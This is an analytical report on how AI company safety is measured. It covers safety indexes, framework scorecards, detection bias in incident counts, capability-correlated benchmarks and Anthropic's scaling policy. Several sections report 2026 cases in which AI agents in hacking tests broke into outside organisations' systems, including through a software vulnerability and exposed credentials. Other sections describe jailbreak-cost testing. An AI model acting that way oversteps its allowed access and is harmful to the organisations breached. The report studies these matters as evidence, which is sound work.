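The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that may match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then across the six domains.

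| Company | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Grade | Answered the survey | Has a published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

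The institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C. One passage in its report lists the grade as a C+, but OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 required for a C+.

Companies with a published framework average 1.78 and the others 0.64. The frameworks are one of the six domains that the experts graded, and judging by the letter grades, that domain accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap. The rest could arise because frameworks make companies safer or because of a selection effect.

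The index has the same problem with voluntary commitments. A company can gain credit for signing the Seoul commitments or the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another indicator covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. These are reasonable things to grade, but they are closer to signs of what a company already intended than to results. Anyone who used the index to test whether signing commitments makes a company safer would find a correlation partly because signing raises the score.

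The reviewers sometimes make causal judgements. The report says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent leadership on safety. This is a counterfactual claim that the companies would do less if Chinese rules did not require it. The claim is plausible because Chinese regulators require security assessments before a model's public release, but the index provides no way to test it.

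A company's business model also affects its grade. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that, like Mistral, publish their model weights and let customers build in whatever controls they need. Publishing weights does mean giving up some safeguards, so a lower grade may fairly reflect the risk. But the grade then partly reflects how Mistral distributes its models rather than how careful it means to be. The reviewers' other complaints included that Mistral's leaders play down the risks of advanced AI and that the company has no published framework.

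Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Another panel might put less weight on existential safety, in which six of the nine companies got an F. Because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed.

### Companies that do not answer

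The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also have the four lowest scores. One possible reason is that caring less about safety makes a company both less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it and more likely to have poor practices.

Not answering the survey also lowers a company's score directly, because answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If the reviewers weighted the ten equally, this indicator could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07. That is enough to explain why Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, but much too little to explain the other differences between companies that answered and companies that did not.

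Missing information may matter more. The survey has sixteen questions on whistleblowing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. A company with a good unpublished policy can get credit by describing it in the survey, but if it doesn't respond, it looks as if it has no policy. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret a lack of evidence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there.

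Suppose a scorecard has ten questions and a company doesn't answer them. Public records show that it has three of the practices and lacks one, but it may or may not have the other six. Its true score is between 3 and 9, so a rival that answers every question and scores 6 could be better or worse. If the scorers count every unknown as a failure, they will give the silent company a 3 and rank it below the rival with more confidence than the evidence supports. Wang and colleagues follow this rule, giving a company zero on any indicator for which they found no adequate document. Publishing both ends of the range would be more honest, but would give companies less reason to answer.

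Answering the survey is also not a stable sign of a careful company. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) answered, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not (Future of Life Institute, 2025). By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were answering, and xAI had failed to respond for the first time since the first edition. That summer, xAI also fell from fourth place to seventh. Its failure to respond may have contributed, but the reviewers had other reasons for marking it down, including reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors.

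### Grading frameworks as documents

Grading the same kind of document for every company can keep those that publish more from gaining an advantage. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored only the text of twelve safety frameworks. An earlier version of their ratings used everything that companies published. They changed this partly because large companies publish more, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework commits the company to keep doing it.

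The scorecard used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. On each criterion, a company's framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with firm promises scoring higher than vague ones. One criterion was whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

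All the scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's framework got 34%, OpenAI's 33%, G42's 24%, Meta's 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. Microsoft and Amazon got 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company. The scores predate Anthropic's release of a new version of its policy in February 2026.

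These results leave out six companies that promised a framework in Seoul and published nothing. If we gave each of them a zero, the median would fall from 18% to between 13% and 14%. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging how good existing frameworks are, but it would be misleading when judging the Seoul commitments, because the remaining companies had all kept part of their promise.

A score for a document is weak evidence of what the company does. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. They also assess whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good, so a company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. A company with strong unpublished practices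 would score too low.

A company's rank can depend on whether a scorecard judges its documents or its conduct. SaferAI scores Meta's framework slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because Meta's describes more specific threats and how the company will monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's wording leaves the company more discretion. The AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta overall. Its reviewers also graded Google DeepMind higher on frameworks alone, with a C to Meta's C−, although the institute based that domain on SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

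The scorecards rank most companies similarly, though. Eight companies appear both in this evaluation and in the study of the White House commitments, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in both, and Nvidia and Cohere the bottom two. The two studies used different questions and evidence, so their similar results suggest that the differences between companies are real. But a company that was careful to begin with, or had more staff to write policies, would do well on any list of safety practices, so the similarity does not clarify what caused the differences.

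Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. They conclude that higher scores are feasible, which is convincing in that some company has already made each of these commitments. But the companies that adopted a provision may have been those for which it was easiest, so the same step might be much harder for Cohere than it was for Anthropic. The researchers add that closing the gap could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk, which a study of frameworks would need to test.

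### Whether public grading changes companies

A scorecard may be useful even if its ranking reflects only selection, because the prospect of a bad grade could persuade a company to improve. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to create reputational pressure that counteracts the commercial pressure to neglect safety. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Detailed scores can also show a company what it lacks, and a rival's example makes it harder for the company to claim that a commitment is impractical.

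There is a little evidence for this. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He also pointed out that more than half of them now answer it, though hardly any were interested at first. But Tegmark is describing the success of his own project, and a company can answer a survey without changing anything else. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen on an older index, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, she found that the index gave social movements information they could use. This finding doesn't show whether the companies then treated their users better.

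Of the eight companies in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, four fell by at least one grade, three stayed the same and only Meta rose. The reviewers thought that several leading companies had weakened earlier commitments to pause. This does not show that grading has failed, since the companies might have got worse faster without it. The index had also changed a little between the editions, with a new reviewer and new indicators on safety incidents and military use. Meta's rise might be due to a change of leadership rather than to grading, since the reviewers noticed a shift in the company's attitude to risk afterwards.

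If scores rise in future, companies may have learnt what graders reward. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they disclosed about themselves, partly out of fairness, because each company then controls its own score. A company can therefore raise its score by disclosing a practice it has followed for years. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may also encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

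Graders could test the effect of grading by randomising which indicators they publish. They could score every company on all the indicators in private, publish the results for a random half, and check a year later whether the companies had improved more on that half. Grading a random half of the companies would teach them little, because there are only about a dozen and each can read its rivals' results. Even with randomised indicators, a company might move staff from the unpublished topics to the published ones, which would look like a success although the company was no safer overall. The graders would also need evidence beyond what a company writes about itself, such as the findings of an inspector who has seen the safeguards in use, because otherwise a company could raise its score just by writing more.

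## Incident reports and safety test scores as measures of outcome

To find out whether a safety practice works, researchers need to record who adopted it and measure the outcome it should improve. The scorecards mostly cover practices. The main evidence on outcomes comes from reports of incidents in which an AI system did something dangerous, and from scores on tests of how safely models behave. Companies influence both, because they decide how hard to look for incidents and which ones to announce, and their spending on training affects how their models score on many safety tests.

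### Companies that look harder report more

Suppose a careful company has 10 serious failures in a year and finds 80% of them, while a hurried company has 20 and finds 30%. If both report everything they find, the careful company reports 8 failures and the hurried one 6. The careful company looks worse, although it had half as many failures. This distortion, called *detection bias*, arises when those who look harder for failures find and report more of them. It grows if the hurried company announces only half of what it finds, because the public then sees 8 failures at the careful company and 3 at the hurried one.

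Detection bias also distorts comparisons between a company and its own past. Suppose the hurried company starts to monitor its test logs closely. Its engineers fix some of the problems they find, so its failures fall from 20 to 15. But the company now detects 80% of its failures, so its reports double from 6 to 12.

Medical researchers have documented this problem with blood clots after surgery, which American hospitals report as a measure of quality. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, used insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often each hospital scanned patients for clots. The group that scanned least averaged 32 scans and 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, while the group that scanned most averaged 167 scans and 13.5 clots, with clot rates adjusted for the patients' risks.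 Hospitals with more signs of quality, such as accreditations, gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with the fewest (95.5% against 93.3%), but recorded more clots (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000). Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015), in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure*, note that several studies have found this bias.

Dividing clots by scans gives roughly 16 clots per 100 scans in the group of hospitals that scanned least and 8 in the group that scanned most. This suggests that the group that scanned most was also scanning patients with weaker signs of a clot. If those hospitals had scanned more only because more of their patients had symptoms, we would expect their scans to find clots about as often as scans elsewhere.

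Some of the extra clots may also be less serious. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review, found clots in 5.5% of patients when doctors scanned only those who seemed to need it. One study with routine scans on the seventh day found clots in 15.1%, and another with scans twice a week found them in 20.7%. Routine scanning finds more clots in the deep veins, but it has not reduced the number of clots in the lungs, which are more dangerous. Similarly, an AI company that searches its logs thoroughly may add many minor incidents to its total.

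### The 2026 disclosures

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability, when they should have attacked only practice targets. The four cases became known in different ways.

In OpenAI's case, the victim reported the attack first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had caught an autonomous AI agent in its systems, without knowing whose it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a presentation by OpenAI to show that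 the company made the connection only on 20 July, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, after which the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI published these details in a technical report in August. A company that investigates its own mistakes and publishes the results gives its critics more to criticise, which is another form of detection bias.

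OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April and had gone undiscovered for up to three months. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. According to The State of AI, a news site, two of the three organisations had not noticed the incidents. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have looked until much later.

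The press first made Meta's case public. In early August, Mann cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta confirmed the incident. Huo (2026), a radio reporter, called the company's statement brief and vague. It is unclear when Meta learned of the incident, or whether it would have announced it without the press report.

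Even less is known about Google's case. According to an article quoted in a later post by Willison (2026), Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and Google confirmed this in September. It is unclear who discovered the incidents.

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all arose in tests involving the same outside company, Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes those at Anthropic and Meta to configuration errors that gave the models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agent got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability. Irregular said that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Model's Hack Mirrors Previous OpenAI and Anthropic Security Breaches*. A researcher who treated these two cases as independent evidence about the companies' safety practices would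 partly be counting one supplier's mistake twice.

### What an equal search might find

If every company searched its test logs as Anthropic did, the number of reported incidents would probably rise, but nobody knows by how much or whether the ranking of companies would change. A company that has reported no incidents may have had none, may not have looked for them, or may not run tests of this kind. Testing models for dangerous abilities is itself a safety practice, but it creates opportunities for this sort of failure because companies often switch off some safeguards during the tests to find out what a model can do. A company that skipped the tests would have no such failures to report.

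A fair comparison would at least divide incidents by the number of test runs. Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. The same figure for the other companies would help, although a model has more opportunities to cause an incident in a run lasting days than in one lasting minutes.

The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. Anthropic's July disclosure and Google's each involved three organisations, and Meta's involved one. OpenAI wrote in late July that it had found no other case as severe as the one at Hugging Face. It also said that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI therefore had one breach, five, or more, depending on the definition. By the narrowest count, it ties with Meta for the fewest, although its models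 broke out by exploiting a vulnerability, while Meta's used access that someone had left open.

Two independent searches of the same logs could give a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose the careful company in the earlier example finds 8 failures and an outside team finds 5, including 4 that the company also found. The company found 80% of the failures on the outside team's list, so the true total is about 8 / 0.8 = 10. Suppose the hurried company finds 6 failures and the outside team finds 10, with 3 in common. The company found 30% of the outside team's list, so its true total is about 6 / 0.3 = 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same obvious failures and miss the same subtle ones.

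The outsiders would need access to all the logs. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the Hugging Face incident. But according to Fortune (2026), it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their analysis could not establish how many other incidents OpenAI had missed in May and June.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Test scores largely avoid detection bias, because a tester can put the same questions to every model. But a model may also score well on a safety test because it is more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied how often this happens. They used principal component analysis to combine 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of general abilities, such as mathematics and reading, into a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation between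 models on those tests. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. They did the same for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26.

In the results below, 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship. Higher scores on each test mean a safer model.

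| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
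| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined closely tracked general capability. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA measured general ability at least as well as a typical test designed for that purpose. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

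Compute is expensive, so richer companies can score higher on such tests without doing anything extra for safety. Suppose that a model's score on a safety test rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that a certain safety practice adds 3 points. A rich company that adopts the practice and uses 100 times as much compute as a poor company without it will score 23 points higher. The practice accounts for 3 of those points, and the other 20 are a selection effect. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the extra compute would make the rich company's result worse. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same companies by choosing different tests.

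The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and newer results are mixed. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and grouped the tests by what they claim to measure. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests in the same group. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to score worse. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

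Desai and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their results on reasoning tests than to their results on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

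The way a test is scored can matter as much as its questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. When the researchers gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, the scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how many safe records a model correctly judged safe, the correlation fell to 0.16. On R-Judge's official score, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models, although all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

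Weak models can also look safe because they fail at harmful tasks. AgentHarm, another of the four tests, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its main score doesn't depend on whether the agent refused. Of the 18 models that completed three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B had the safest AgentHarm score. It is a small model that was among the weakest on science questions, and it may have refused more often or tried and failed.

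Other tests show hardly any link with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave unsafely, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of model quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but was among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also rated highly and behaved much more safely. Capability seems to inflate scores on tests of knowledge and judgement more than on tests of what a model is inclined to do. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test also report its correlation with capability. But even a test with no such correlation would favour companies that were already careful, since they would train their models to behave well with or without a particular policy.

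### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index that ranks them on safety on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same type. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when common tricks are used. Refusing harmful requests counts for more in the final score, but a model that refuses everything loses points for refusing harmless ones, so the index avoids the flaw in R-Judge's official score.

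One of the public tests is based on FORTRESS, which contains just over 1,000 expert-written prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud. Scale AI's *Fortress* explains that each harmful prompt comes with a similar harmless one. Scale AI has published only 500 of the prompts, which makes it harder for companies to train a model for the whole test.

The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns. It omits bias, manipulation and political preferences, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. Harmful use of software tools by AI agents is planned for a future version. Artificial Analysis mentions recent incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects, but a refusal score gives little information about that problem, and none about how a company contains an unreleased model during tests.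 Industry partners helped identify the harms of most concern. The main partners, Microsoft and NVIDIA, build AI models, so they have an interest in what such rankings cover.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, and models with public weights on its own machines without any added filters. This reasonably imitates what an attacker would face, but the score reflects the whole product for some companies and only the model for others, so readers can't tell from it whether a difference comes from better training or from a filter.

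### Outcomes that companies cannot improve by looking away

A company can reduce the number of incidents it reports by closing its monitoring team, but that would not improve its results in a test run by outsiders. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, published such a test in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes testing four models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The researchers tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

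*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,200. All four companies have published a safety framework, so merely having a framework does not explain the gap. A lack of money doesn't explain it either, at least for Google. Anthropic and OpenAI may have better filters, but the test doesn't show whether a framework led them to build those filters or they would have built them anyway.

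Common outside tests therefore exist, and they are spreading. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes another, published in December, which found large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Open-weight models did worst. But outsiders mostly test models already on sale, whereas the incidents of 2026 happened inside the companies' testing programmes, and some involved models the public could not use.

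Mandatory reporting could cover those cases. Some laws already require developers to report certain serious incidents, but comparing counts fairly would also require a common definition. For example, the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has two entries on what appears to be the same event at Meta. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to the other company's systems and classes them as harm. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, but still counts the attack as harm. AI wrote both summaries. Anyone who counted entries would record two incidents for Meta, only one of them with damage.

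Even with a perfect definition, a company can report only the incidents it has found. A reporting rule would also need to require companies to keep logs and search them, or it would reward them for not looking. Inspectors could test the searches by planting harmless imitation break-outs in the logs. If a company found only 6 out of 20, it would probably be missing most of the real ones too.

Reports from victims don't depend on how hard the developer looks. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents by itself and would have announced the attack whatever OpenAI did. But such reports are a haphazard source at present. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, and Hugging Face could not tell whose agents it had caught. Developers could at least label the internet traffic from their tests so that victims would know whom to contact.

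## Accounts from inside companies and what happened when commitments became costly

Incident counts and test scores show what happened at a company but not why. To find out whether a policy caused a decision, researchers can trace the steps between the two inside a single company. At each step, they ask what they would expect to see if the policy had no effect. Political scientists call this *process tracing*. It suits an industry with only a dozen adopters because it needs just one case, though the result may not hold for other companies.

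Much of the available evidence would look the same whether or not a safety policy affected a company's decisions. Suppose a launch was delayed, and a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the policy caused the delay. A press release crediting the policy might appear in 90% of cases where it did and 80% of cases where it didn't, because companies like to take credit. Finding the press release should therefore raise the estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. An email from a product manager complaining that the policy is holding up the launch is more informative. If such an email would turn up in 60% of cases where the policy caused the delay and 15% of cases where it didn't, finding one should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

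Outsiders mostly see the press releases. In the case of Anthropic's RSP, they also have a detailed account by someone who worked on it.

### From Anthropic's policy to its filters

In February 2026, Anthropic credited its RSP with stronger safeguards and gave the example of classifiers developed to comply with the policy's ASL-3 standard. On the same day, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of the policy, published a longer account of his own, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky (2026) says he believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on certain dangerous subjects better than they would have without "something very much like the RSP".

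Karnofsky says researchers chose to build the classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to withstand jailbreaks. Dated documents support part of his account. In October 2024, seven months before it activated the protections, Anthropic published its plans for meeting the ASL-3 standard, which included classifiers that check user inputs and model outputs and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore didn't invent the connection between the classifiers and the RSP afterwards. But researchers who wanted to build classifiers anyway might also have presented them as a way to meet the RSP, since that would help them get staff and computing power.

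Karnofsky puts more weight on the work of getting the filters into Anthropic's products. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap and update them. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who should be exempt, and work with the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms. Many of these people were busy with other work and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, took part in decisions across the company and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky reported to this officer and advised teams on what the policy required. He thinks that without the policy, only some people would have prioritised the work, and the filters would have been weak because so many things had to go right.

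The RSP most plausibly made a difference by settling disputes between departments. Karnofsky acknowledges that companies manage other projects involving many departments, but he points out that this goal was an odd one for a business. If the policy had done nothing, managers would have settled these disputes by referring to customers, costs or their own views on bioweapons. Notes from the meetings could show whether they did, but outsiders can't read them.

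The policy may also have helped keep the filters in place. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky has since seen many decisions about changing the filters or granting exemptions, and says people often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update to the report. This is a modest form of the embarrassment that Simmons and others think makes commitments binding.

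### Side effects as evidence

Karnofsky's complaints about the RSP are in some ways better evidence of its influence than his praise, because a policy has to change something to have harmful side effects.

He thinks the RSP led Anthropic to spend more on security, but that much of the effort went into protecting model weights and especially limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. He considers the limits a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. If he is right, the policy changed what the security staff did, but whether it made the company more secure is less clear.

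Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it had to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably meet even without the limits on outgoing data. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic did a lot of work to meet its standard but also adjusted the standard as the deadline arrived. On the less demanding reading, the standard had little depth in the sense used by Downs and his co-authors.

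The most striking complaint is about the thresholds for even more dangerous capabilities. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. This suggests that staff took the RSP seriously, since nobody would feel such pressure if they expected the company to ignore its policy. It also suggests that a company could comply without becoming safer by judging a model to be less capable than it is.

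Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. But the company had little room for error by February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the next threshold for AI research, though it said that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Partly for that reason, it had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for models like this one whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it did so. Two weeks later, a new version of the RSP replaced the threshold with a higher one.

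### How far to trust an insider

Karnofsky knows things that outsiders don't, but he wasn't at Anthropic to see how it set priorities before it had a policy of this kind. He helped METR develop and promote the idea of these policies in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its own, and joined the company full-time in January 2025.

He also has an interest in the conclusion. The successes he reports support an idea he helped invent, and the failures justify a revision he had been pushing for since February 2025. His openness about failures is therefore less reassuring than it would be from someone defending the old policy. Some of his admissions still go against his interests. He isn't sure that resistance to jailbreaks was worth all the effort, he accepts some blame for the emphasis on model weights, and his remarks about pressure are awkward for his employer.

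One reader who replied to his post doubts that the filters achieved much. The reader estimates that any model can be jailbroken in about ten hours, which would hardly delay someone seriously trying to build a biological weapon, but admits having spent only about five hours thinking about the subject. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, researchers failed to find a universal jailbreak for a newer Claude model, which is some evidence that the filters work better than this reader thinks.

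A witness with different interests would be more persuasive, such as a product manager who lost a launch date because of the RSP and still resents it. Budgets from before September 2023 would also help, since the policy deserves less credit for the filters against bioweapons if the company had already budgeted staff to build them.

Karnofsky thinks a commitment has little or no effect on a company that made it only to look good, and that the company will probably abandon it once it becomes a real constraint. The policies rely on employees who take them seriously. He hopes that outside pressure will lead indifferent companies to hire such people, or to copy the visible parts of what better companies do.

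If this is right, a safety framework does more at careful companies than at hurried ones, the reverse of what we assumed in the invented industry. But Karnofsky's evidence comes almost entirely from a company he regards as sincere, so we can't tell from it how an insincere one would behave.

### Whether other companies followed Anthropic

The order of events fits Anthropic's claim that its RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework to December 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit.

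But the order would be the same if all three companies were responding to the same pressures and Anthropic was the quickest. Karnofsky recalls that the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak when these policies appeared. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers had begun to warn of catastrophic risks a few months earlier, and a British summit on AI safety and an American executive order on AI were about to follow. All three companies had also signed the White House commitments in July 2023. A company that expected regulation had a reason to show that it could govern itself, whatever Anthropic did.

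The companies may also have taken the idea for their frameworks from a common source. Karnofsky and METR were promoting it in 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have learned of it without Anthropic's example. This would explain why the frameworks similarly pair capability thresholds with safeguards. GovAI writes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but doesn't give the evidence for this.

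Early drafts would help separate these explanations. If OpenAI was already writing a framework in August 2023, Anthropic can't have given OpenAI the idea, though it may have sped up the work. If OpenAI started in October and circulated the RSP among the people drafting its own policy, Anthropic's claim would be much stronger. An odd detail shared by several frameworks would also suggest copying if neither METR nor any government had asked for it.

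The spread of filters against bioweapons raises the same problem. OpenAI says it set out its plans for stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3, but the reason it gives is that its models were approaching the threshold in its own framework. Leading companies tend to reach similar capabilities around the same time, so the timing alone is weak evidence of imitation.

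Anthropic's example probably affected the timing and form of the other frameworks more than whether they existed. Any such influence would be a spillover, which a comparison between Anthropic and its rivals would not measure.

### When the promise to pause became expensive

If a safety commitment constrains a company's behavior, we would expect the company to sometimes keep it even when it conflicts with what the company wants, rather than drop it as we would expect if the commitment only showed which companies were already careful. These conflicts are therefore the most informative cases.

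There were minor examples in the RSP's first year. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy allowed. Somebody was evidently checking compliance to the day, which suggests the policy mattered. But the company then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work.

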